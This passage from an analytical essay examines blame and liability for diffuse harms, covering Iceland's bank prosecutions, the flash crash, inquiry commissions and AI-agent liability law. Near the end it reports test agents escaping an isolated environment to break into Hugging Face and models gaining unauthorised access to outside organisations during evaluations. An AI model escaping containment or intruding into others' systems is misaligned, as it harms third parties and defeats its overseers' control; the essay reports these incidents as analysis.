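| Alleged failure | Outcome |
|---|---|
| He did not take measures to avoid a foreseeable danger | Dismissed before trial |
| He did not have the financial risks to the state properly analysed | Dismissed before trial |
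| He did not make effective use of a government group that monitored the danger | Not guilty |
| He did not take the initiative to reduce the size of the banks | Not guilty |
| He did not ensure that one bank's foreign savings accounts moved to a subsidiary, to protect the state from claims | Not guilty |
| He did not hold the ministerial meetings on the crisis that the constitution required | Guilty |

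The 15 judges were divided and gave Haarde no punishment. The European Court of Human Rights later rejected his complaint about the trial. Critics said the court had convicted him on a technicality, and many Icelanders thought it unfair that only he had stood trial. A report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly objected that the case had confused political mistakes with crimes. *The Case Against Leaders* defends the verdict as a broader moral criticism of a prime minister who knew of a grave danger and did not bring it formally before his government. The judges assumed he understood the danger, partly because he had a degree in economics. That assumption is reasonable, but it could mean a less qualified prime minister would have escaped conviction for the same failure.

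The Icelandic bankers faced a special prosecutor whose office had about 100 staff and close to 200 cases. Gunnlaugsson's *How Did the Icelandic Criminal Justice System Respond to the Banking Collapse* reports a 2012 survey in which 67% of respondents expected the prosecutor's work to lead to no convictions. But by November 2016, courts had sentenced more than 20 bankers to prison, for a total of 63 years. Of the 20 cases that had reached the courts, 12 had ended in final guilty verdicts and two in acquittals, and six were still pending.

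Most of the cases concerned market manipulation or "mandate fraud", in which someone abuses their authority to act for a company. The best-known case began in September 2008, when Kaupthing announced that a Qatari sheikh was buying 5% of its shares. The purchase appeared to show that a wealthy outsider had confidence in the bank, but Kaupthing itself had lent all the money. In 2015, the Supreme Court sentenced Kaupthing's chairman, two of its executives and one of its largest shareholders to prison terms of four to five and a half years.

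Iceland's record is evidence that a determined prosecutor can convict senior bankers after a financial collapse. It does not show that the nine Americans would have been convicted too, because they were suspected of different conduct under different laws. But Iceland did make a much greater effort. Gunnlaugsson calculates that a US prosecutor's office with as many staff per person in the population as Iceland's would have employed about 100,000 people.

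### Proving a wrong without explaining the crisis

The Icelandic verdicts prove that particular people committed particular wrongs, but not that those wrongs caused the collapse. Kaupthing had already grown far too large when it financed the sheikh's purchase, and it failed only weeks later. Haarde was convicted of failing to hold meetings, but the judges acquitted him of failing to make the banks smaller, the count closest to the cause of the disaster. Even if he had held the meetings, his ministers might have decided to do nothing.

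The timing of several suspected wrongs in the United States raises the same difficulty. Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch are suspected of misleading investors about losses in 2007, after lenders had made many of the bad loans. Their statements cannot have caused those loans, though they may have made the later panic worse, because nobody knew which companies were safe. Banks also allegedly concealed the poor quality of the loans they sold, which is more closely connected to the crisis. If investors had known, they might have bought fewer securities, and lenders would then have had less reason to make such loans. But one honest bank might only have lost business to the others, much as one cautious hospital could not have prevented the shortage.

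None of these inquiries calculated anyone's share of the harm, and they could hardly have done so. Exact Shapley values for just the ten companies that the US commission studied would require more than a thousand estimates of how bad the crisis would have been if different combinations of them had been involved. The four large US settlements don't measure these shares either, because prosecutors negotiated them to resolve particular claims. They total about $42 billion, roughly 0.2% of the $20 trillion estimate. This fits Thompson's view that the harm can be larger than everyone's blame put together.

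The convictions and settlements still served a purpose. A bank that lies to investors has wronged them whether or not it helped to cause a recession, and a court can rule on the lie without deciding the bank's part in the recession.

### Where AI agents resemble the mortgage chain

The crisis most closely resembles cases in which each company in a chain relies on unchecked work from the one before. If a developer's tests show that its purchasing agent ignores warnings about scarce drugs, and it sells the agent to hospitals without telling them, it is in much the same position as a bank that found bad loans in its samples and did not disclose them. An investigator could prove the developer's failure from the test results and sales documents, without working out how every agent contributed to a shortage. Errors can also be shared in both cases, because many investors relied on the same few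 rating agencies and many agents rely on a few models. The platform in the shortage example resembles the Federal Reserve, since each could limit everyone's conduct at once.

The analogy is weaker where nobody had a warning or profited from the harm. Concerns about risky lending built up over several years, and people at almost every stage were making money from it. The five hospitals had no warning and gained nothing from the clinic's loss. Agents can also interact so quickly that the harm is over before anyone notices a pattern. An inquiry might then find no equivalent of the Countrywide executives who discussed a possible catastrophe and carried on lending.

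Fraud cases would also be harder to bring, because they depend on what a person knew. People at a bank had to prepare the documents that misled investors, and their emails could show what they knew. If an agent writes a misleading description of a product and no one reads it before publication, there may be no person who knew it was false. Prosecutors could still ask whether the operator was reckless to publish it unread, but that is a different charge. They would also have to find out who the operator was, whereas Citigroup's identity was never in doubt.

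Agents could make an investigation easier in one respect. Investigators can use a complete log to see exactly what an agent had read before it acted, whereas Levin's staff had to use emails and interviews to reconstruct what bankers knew. Investigators would still need the company to hand over the log, and Goldman Sachs was slow to produce documents even for the US Senate.

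## What other disaster investigations show about diffuse causes

Investigators of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 had better records than Levin's staff. US regulators had data on every trade in the futures contract at the centre of the crash, including which accounts bought and sold. The crash is also a close parallel to harm from an agent ecosystem, because automated traders and people reacted to one another within minutes. Investigators still disagreed about its cause, and the trader whom prosecutors convicted may have had little to do with the crash.

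### Thirty-six minutes in May

The contract was the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth roughly $50,000. The SEC, which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. Their staff released preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the regulators' account, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds figures for the worst 15 seconds.

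| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second, passed contracts rapidly among themselves. They traded over 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the index fell 1.7% |
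| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange's safety system paused trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and the E-mini soon began to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In the stock market, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where they had been at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | Most prices were back near their earlier level |

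The fall spread from futures to shares when arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets, bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, and Apple's briefly traded at almost $100,000.

The fund company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This may have created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders increased the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, which could have made the program sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

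### Whether one large order was the cause

The regulators' staff concluded that this order had set off the crash in a market already unsettled by bad economic news from Europe. But Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", although he agreed that the markets "went into shock" after the firm began to sell.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected that the order was too small to explain the crash. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and the company that placed the order sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, that company's sales were less than 5% of the total. CME Group also called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice.

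CME Group had an interest in defending its market, and a share of volume is a poor measure of pressure on prices when much of the volume comes from traders passing contracts among themselves. Net selling is a better measure. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the investors who had mainly bought or mainly sold by the end of the day. Between 2:32 and the pause, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The automated program sold about 35,000 in the same period, so it could account for the whole imbalance by itself. The order is therefore a plausible but-for cause, although nobody knows who else would have sold without it.

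Other researchers looked for what had made the market so fragile. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, present what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one place. They note that such a crash can be extremely costly for the seller, so the party that contributed most may also have been a victim. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a third paper of that name, found that reports of trades in a popular S&P 500 fund began arriving late just as the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system labelled the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately. They could not tell whether the delays had frightened traders away or had resulted from frantic trading.

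WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* reports that most people at an industry conference doubted that the one order was responsible for the crash. They blamed almost everyone, including the fund's traders for using a badly designed program and small investors for leaving automatic orders to sell when prices fell. Several of these explanations could be true together, since an order that the market would absorb on a calm day may be too large when traders are nervous.

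### Sixteen accounts that behaved as usual

High-frequency traders were obvious suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues could study them because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC, as employees or contractors, and had access to confidential records. They examined every E-mini trade made during regular hours from 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. They used trades from the three days before the crash to identify accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much. They classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

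| | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts active on an average day, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest net holding | About 4,000 contracts | No more than 1,500 |
| Did their usual response to price changes alter as prices fell? | Not significantly | Yes |

Neither group was likely to absorb an order for 75,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders bought at first, but shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and prices fell further. They were also good at trading just before the price moved. On the three earlier days, they made about a third of all sales that accepted a buyer's existing offer, but 55% of the last such sales before the price dropped.

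An earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version draws no conclusion about cause from the link between their trades and prices, and emphasises that their behaviour did not change. Both could be right, because a habit that does no damage on a calm day may deepen a crash. An investigator who looked only for unusual conduct would have missed these 16 accounts, and five hospitals that placed their usual orders. But it would be hard to blame the traders for not supporting the market, since nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying.

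The study and the official account are not fully independent, because the regulators' staff relied partly on an early draft of the study. Its data also covered only completed trades, so it would largely miss the next suspect's orders, which he never meant to complete.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash, police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who worked from his bedroom in London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. His large sell orders allegedly pushed prices down by making other traders think that many people wanted to sell. The authorities said this contributed to the crash.

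| Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Original criminal case | 22 counts, with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years |
| Civil case | The CFTC accused him of manipulating the E-mini market on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014 |
| Guilty plea, November 2016 | One count of wire fraud and one of spoofing |
| Civil settlement | $38 million in sanctions and a permanent trading ban |
| Sentence, January 2020 | A year of home detention, in addition to four months he had already spent in jail |

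MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016) reports the civil penalties, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports the original counts and the sentence. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Navinder Sarao pleads guilty to spoofing and wire fraud* (2016), Sarao admitted to defrauding futures markets over five years and making $12.8 million from it.

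Prosecutors asked the judge to give the trader no more jail time. Their reasons, listed in Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader*, included his "extraordinary cooperation", his autism diagnosis, and the loss of most of his trading fortune to fraudsters. Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that the judge still insisted on some punishment for endangering the global economy, while the trader's contribution to the crash remained much debated.

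Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They reconstructed the list of waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found the excess of sell orders that spoofing would produce. But those orders were far from the current price, and imbalances that far away had almost no effect on later prices on the days they tested. They concluded that the fund company's order and the nervous market were enough to explain the crash. They also argued that even if the market would not have crashed without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

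They could not rule him out completely, because some trading programs might have searched for distant orders and reacted to them, and outside analysts have never had access to those programs. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by saying that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, even though the official account begins with a futures order.

Sarao's guilt did not depend on settling this, because spoofing is a crime whether or not the market crashes. But his case shows that fault and contribution can differ widely. He broke the law but probably contributed little to the crash, while the fund company may have contributed most with an order that the exchange considered legitimate. An inquiry into fault could still have asked who at the company approved a $4.1 billion sale without a price limit. The regulators' staff described the seller only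 as a mutual fund complex, but Aldrich and colleagues identify it as Waddell & Reed.

### Two commissions and the question of names

Congress created the 9/11 Commission to find out why the government had not prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Its ten members, from both parties, published a best-selling report in 2004 but deliberately blamed no individuals. Thompson quotes a co-chair later saying that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The co-chair added that if one paragraph had criticised Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser at the time of the attacks, the New York Times would have written about nothing else.

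Thompson argues that this choice weakened the commission's recommendations. The commissioners blamed a "failure of imagination", which suggests only that everyone should be more imaginative. They also wrote that "information was not shared", without identifying who should have shared it, so a reformer could not tell which jobs to redesign. For example, the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke had less direct access to President Bush than to President Clinton. That might have been a misjudgement by Rice and others or a fault in how the White House was organised, and the two call for different remedies. Many of the commission's proposals did give duties to particular officials, but Thompson found little connection between those proposals and the commission's account of what had gone wrong.

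His criticism is persuasive about the diagnosis, but it does not prove that naming people would have led to more reform. Congress ignored or weakened many of the commission's recommendations, though it did create the proposed post of director of national intelligence. The co-chair's fear was also reasonable, because the commissioners were political appointees. The financial crisis commission split mainly over causes, and some of its dissenters voted in private to refer named executives to prosecutors. Publicity may therefore divide a commission more than the names themselves do.

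The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster was less political. In April 2010, a rig drilling for BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. President Obama appointed seven people, most of them independent experts, and asked them how to prevent another spill. They found that a "series of identifiable mistakes" by BP, its contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean, had led directly to the blowout. For example, supervisors had ignored early warnings about important equipment. The mistakes were so widespread that the commissioners doubted the safety culture of the whole industry.

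They also examined the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. The agency had to both encourage drilling and keep it safe. It had granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations. Corruption made this worse, but Thompson thinks the agency would probably have neglected safety even without it, because its two tasks conflicted. The government later split the agency into three parts.

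This commission did not try to blame particular employees either, but it described mistakes specifically enough for a reader to see which company had made them and what kind of job each involved. That is most of what Thompson wants from an inquiry. To redesign an organisation, he says, investigators need to know who did what, even if they don't want to punish anyone.

### How aviation separates causes from blame

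Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can still do so in separate proceedings. Under US law, no one can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so claimants have to prove fault without them.

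The main argument for this model is that people speak more freely when their words will not be used to punish them. A pilot who misread an instrument may be the only person who knows why, and the explanation could reveal a confusing display in hundreds of other aircraft. The United States applies the same idea to errors that cause no accident. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly. The scheme has collected well over a million reports. A pilot who expected a fine would have had little reason to file a report, though the total doesn't prove that protection made the reports more honest.

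An investigation can avoid blame and still describe what individuals did. Accident reports commonly describe what the captain, the first officer and the controller each did, often minute by minute and by role instead of name. The 9/11 Commission could have described officials' decisions this way, although readers could easily have identified officials in prominent posts.

The drawback is that findings may not support sanctions, as with Uber's managers after the Tempe crash. A prosecutor needs evidence of what particular people knew and decided, and may have to question witnesses again after their memories have faded. The model also suits honest mistakes much better than deliberate wrongdoing. An investigator's promise of protection would have been a poor response to Sarao, who had concealed what he was doing for profit.

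### Comparing the records

| Inquiry | Access to data | Independence | Whom it named | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash staff report | Every E-mini trade by account, but not everyone's trading programs | The regulators were examining markets they supervised | No individual; prosecutors charged Sarao later | Automatic trading pauses for individual shares, and a new system for tracking orders |
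| 9/11 Commission | Hundreds of interviews and thousands of documents, some top secret | Political appointees from both parties | It blamed no individual | A director of national intelligence, but many other proposals failed |
| Deepwater Horizon commission | No power to compel evidence | Mostly outside experts | Three companies and a government agency | The government split the regulator into three |
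| US air accident investigations | Flight recorders, wreckage and compulsory evidence | A permanent board outside the aviation regulator | Companies and people's roles, without liability | Safety recommendations that the transport department must answer |

The flash crash investigation had the best data. Its staff knew which account had made each E-mini trade, but researchers still dispute what would have happened without the large order or without Sarao's orders. The Deepwater Horizon commission had weaker powers but reached firmer conclusions, partly because it was studying one well and three companies whose employees had made recognisable errors. Establishing that a supervisor ignored a warning is easier than predicting what thousands of traders would have done in different circumstances.

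Thompson attributes the commissions' successes to knowledge and independence, which he compares with the knowledge and freedom he thinks a person must have to be blamed. The comparison is helpful, but a few famous disasters are weak evidence for it. The 9/11 Commission had extensive access to secrets and still held back for political reasons. Air accident boards have a further advantage because they can apply lessons from one crash to the next, whereas a commission on a single disaster closes after it reports.

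Reform also depended on someone having the power to carry it out. After the flash crash, CME Group asked regulators to introduce common price limits and automatic pauses, and to abolish placeholder orders that let a valuable share sell for a penny. The SEC soon banned those orders and approved pauses for individual shares. It could act without deciding who had caused the crash, because a pause can interrupt a cascade whatever sets it off.

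### Who could investigate an agent ecosystem

An investigator of harm from many agents would need several powers that these inquiries had only in part:

- To order developers, operators, model providers and platforms to preserve their records immediately and hand them over, including the link between each account and its operator.
- To obtain working copies of the agents involved. The flash crash researchers could see trades and orders but could not test the programs behind them.
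- To protect honest witnesses, while a separate authority gathers its own evidence for penalties.
- To work independently of AI companies and of any agency whose job is to promote AI.
- To publish who did what, at least by role, and require a public response to its recommendations.

The argument about candour applies more to people than to agents, because logs can show what an agent did. Only the people involved can explain why they gave an agent so much freedom or ignored a failed test, so engineers and managers may need protection even when investigators have every log.

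In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed such a body, a National Algorithms Safety Board that would review plans, monitor systems in use and investigate failures. The United States came closer to this model in 2022, when it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to examine major computer security incidents. That board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked in the industry it examined. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating an attack on US telephone networks.

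No public body appears to have all the necessary powers over AI agents in 2026, though existing authorities have some of them in their own fields. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash involving a self-driving car, and the CFTC can obtain the records of automated futures traders. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, test those models and impose fines, but it does so as an enforcer, not as an investigator that offers witnesses protection. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but that requirement does not create an independent board to investigate them.

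Outside researchers can fill some of the gap if a company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research examined the OpenAI incident with the company's permission, but such access covers only one willing company. A health regulator investigating the clinic's shortage might obtain the five hospitals' orders but still need the developer's voluntary cooperation to see the ordering rule.

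## Deciding who must compensate the victims

None of these inquiries was set up to compensate victims. If a patient fell seriously ill because the clinic had run out of the drug, a good report would explain the shortage, but the patient would still have hospital bills. To recover that money, the patient usually has to prove that someone else is legally liable. Most of the available rules require that a person did something wrong or that a product was defective, and neither is obvious in the shortage example as it stands.

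### What a victim has to prove

Negligence, the most general route, requires that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the injury. Causation is less of an obstacle than the but-for test suggests, because courts make exceptions when a harm had more causes than it needed. If two carelessly lit fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, many US courts will hold whoever lit either one liable. Breach is harder to establish, because a hospital that ordered a normal amount of a drug it needed, without knowing about the other orders, was not careless. If the clinic sued on its own behalf, it would also face the problem that courts in many countries rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as the cost of buying the drug elsewhere.

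Product liability lets a victim injured by a defect in a product sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness. In the United States, the defect can be a mistake in making one item, a dangerous design or a missing warning. For design claims, many states require proof that a safer design was practical, which makes these claims similar to negligence claims. It is also unclear whether an AI model counts as a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, complains that developers take advantage of US courts' uncertainty about this. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, however, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

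An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Someone who authorises another person to act for them can also be liable for wrongs that person commits within that authority. The victim has to prove the relationship, the wrong and the connection between them. These rules are hard to apply to AI agents because software is not a legal person and cannot itself commit a legal wrong. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company or person who deployed the agent authorised what it did, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The supplier may be liable too. In a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

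Strict liability requires neither fault nor a defect. Unlike Floridi's moral version, it covers only things and activities that legislators or courts have singled out, such as keeping wild animals or blasting with explosives. The victim must prove that the defendant was responsible for the thing or activity and that it caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous.

| Route | What the patient must prove | The difficulty in the shortage example |
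|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused | Each order was reasonable given what the hospital knew |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused the injury | Each agent worked as its developer intended, so the patient would have to attack the ordering rule itself |
| Employer's or principal's liability | A wrong by someone acting for the defendant | Nobody who acted for a hospital committed a wrong |
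| Strict liability | A listed thing or activity, and harm of the kind that makes it dangerous | Buying medicine is not on any such list |

### Dividing a loss among several parties

Suppose instead that the platform had shown a running total and a limit of 100 units, and that all five buyers had ignored the limit. A court could then find all five negligent. The patients' losses come to $100,000 and the buyers are equally at fault, but two of them have closed their accounts and nobody can trace them.

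Under proportionate liability, each buyer owes only its own $20,000 share. The three remaining buyers pay $60,000 in total, and the patients bear the other $40,000. Under joint and several liability, each of the three owes the patients the whole loss. The patients could collect the full $100,000 from one buyer, which could then claim contributions from the other two, so each would pay about $33,333. If one of the three went bankrupt, the remaining two would pay $50,000 each.

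The two rules differ in who bears the risk that a wrongdoer disappears. Joint and several liability puts that risk on parties who were at fault instead of on patients who were not, which is a good reason to prefer it when there are five buyers. But it can be harsh on a party whose fault was slight, and many US states have limited it. California keeps it for financial losses such as medical bills but makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Joint and several liability also gets harsher as more parties share the fault. If 5,000 operators were equally at fault and the patients could trace only one, that operator would owe all the damages despite having only one five-thousandth of the fault.

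Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her, and Sindell blamed the drug for her cancerous tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not prove which one had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

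In the shortage example, each buyer took 30 of the 150 units ordered, so dividing liability by market share would again give the patients $60,000. But the patients do not need this rule, because they know that all five buyers contributed. The rule is more useful when one of several identical agents did the harm and nobody can tell which. It requires the agents to be as interchangeable as DES pills, and often they are not. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh switched between models from several providers, and some of those models may have been much more likely than others to write such a post.

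All three rules apply only after a court has found the parties liable. If the platform had shown no total and the five buyers had acted reasonably, as in the original example, there would be no liability to divide and the patients would recover nothing.

### European law in December 2026

A new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that businesses place on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the old directive of 1985, which did not mention software. Several changes would help someone injured by an AI agent:

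- Software is a product, including AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors supply it outside a commercial activity.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible.
- A court must presume that a product was defective if the company withholds that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules or if it obviously malfunctioned. It must also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.
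- If several businesses are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must also consider how it could foreseeably be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. A patient could try to use this requirement against a developer that sold the same ordering rule to all five hospitals, since the developer should have expected the copies to order at the same time. The argument might fail because rival hospitals' agents are not obviously products that people use together. It would be even weaker if five developers had each sold a different agent.

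Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for injuries, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and loss of personal data. The patients could therefore sue, but the clinic could not. The patients would sue the developer, because the directive covers manufacturers and some sellers but not ordinary users such as the hospitals.

Claims against a careless operator depend on each country's own law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In interviews for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), several members of the European Parliament argue that incidents involving AI agents have now exposed gaps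 in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough.

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies but gives victims no right to damages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers of those systems. A company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider. Under amendments that EU legislators adopted in June 2026, the original provider must then supply documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out that kind of use.

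A breach of these duties could help a patient claim compensation, because courts presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules. But legislators have delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, and an agent that restocks a pharmacy may not count as high-risk.

Tool providers fit awkwardly into this scheme. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the companies whose tools it builds in, but an agent may choose a tool itself mid-task. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan observes that no party can then see the whole chain of decisions, and that a deployer may not know which other agents worked on its behalf. If a hospital's agent got false stock levels from a source it found itself, the supplier of those figures might have no duties under the Act. The patients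 might still have a negligence claim against the supplier if they could find out that it was involved.

### American law and California's AB 316

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI agents, so victims rely mostly on state law. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

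AB 316 bars one defence but does not make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or blame someone else. The five hospitals would not need the barred defence, because each could argue that its order was reasonable. Srinivasan adds that when agents from three companies interact, the law does not settle which company is liable for the result.

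Federal officials have so far preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts by itself. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable. His warning is most persuasive for crimes and other wrongs that require intent, since a victim could still sue a careless company for negligence.

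Members of Congress have proposed three different liability standards. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*) and has separate tests for operators and developers (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

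| Proposal | Who could be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | The system had a defective design or lacked a warning, among other grounds |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators | They knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers | They failed to take reasonable precautions, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
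| CLAIM Act | Developers | The system caused harm, even if they took reasonable care |

The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help the clinic's patients, because nobody hacked anything. The CLAIM Act might, if a court accepted that one developer's ordering rule had caused the shortage. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that under the AI LEAD Act, deployers could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent. That would spare small hospitals the cost of a lawsuit, but it would be bad for the patients if the agents were sound and the hospitals' use of them had caused the harm.

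### When AI companies' tests harmed other firms

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research later examined the incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites METR's findings that over 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

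Hugging Face would not need to work out which of the many interacting agents did what in order to seek compensation, because OpenAI had developed all of them and was running them. To win a negligence claim, it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless in containing or supervising the test, and that Hugging Face had suffered losses the court could compensate.

Neither of the lawsuits so far is a claim by Hugging Face for its own losses. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law and relied on AB 316 to stop the company from arguing that the agents had acted by themselves. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the case has no merit. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a suit that likened the company's conduct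 to a public nuisance, a legal term for endangering or obstructing the public. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices and impose penalties based on what it earned from risky parts of its business. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for problems that other AI companies share. Both cases could make future tests safer.

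The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The tests used an environment from another company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that the environment was not connected to the internet, but it was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

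In this case, the victims could sue at least two companies. Anthropic made and ran the models, Irregular supplied the environment, and Anthropic wrote that both could have checked the connections and logs more thoroughly. If a court found both negligent, it could hold them jointly and severally liable in places that keep that rule. The contract between the companies might determine which of them ultimately pays, but it could not take away a victim's right to sue either one. Anthropic did not admit liability when it said it was fixing the problems as if the responsibility were its alone.

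The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Victims cannot claim compensation for harm they don't know about, so they may depend on the company at fault to disclose it. Stanciuc reports that in October, after another Anthropic disclosure, a White House group told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm.

In a third case, the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models for the British government, reported in August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. This time the internet access was deliberate, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A claimant would therefore probably look first at how the institute had supervised the model, and then at what Anthropic had told the institute about the risks.

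Europe's new directive would do little for victims of tests like these. It does not cover companies' losses, and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market, which may be true of a model still in testing.

### Who should pay when several firms' agents interact

In all of these incidents, agents did something that would have been wrong if a person had done it, and an identifiable organisation was in charge. Proposals for new liability rules often work well in such cases, but less well when the harm comes only from interaction.

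| Proposal | One firm's agents break into another company | Several firms' agents produce a false report together | Five hospitals' orders cause a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
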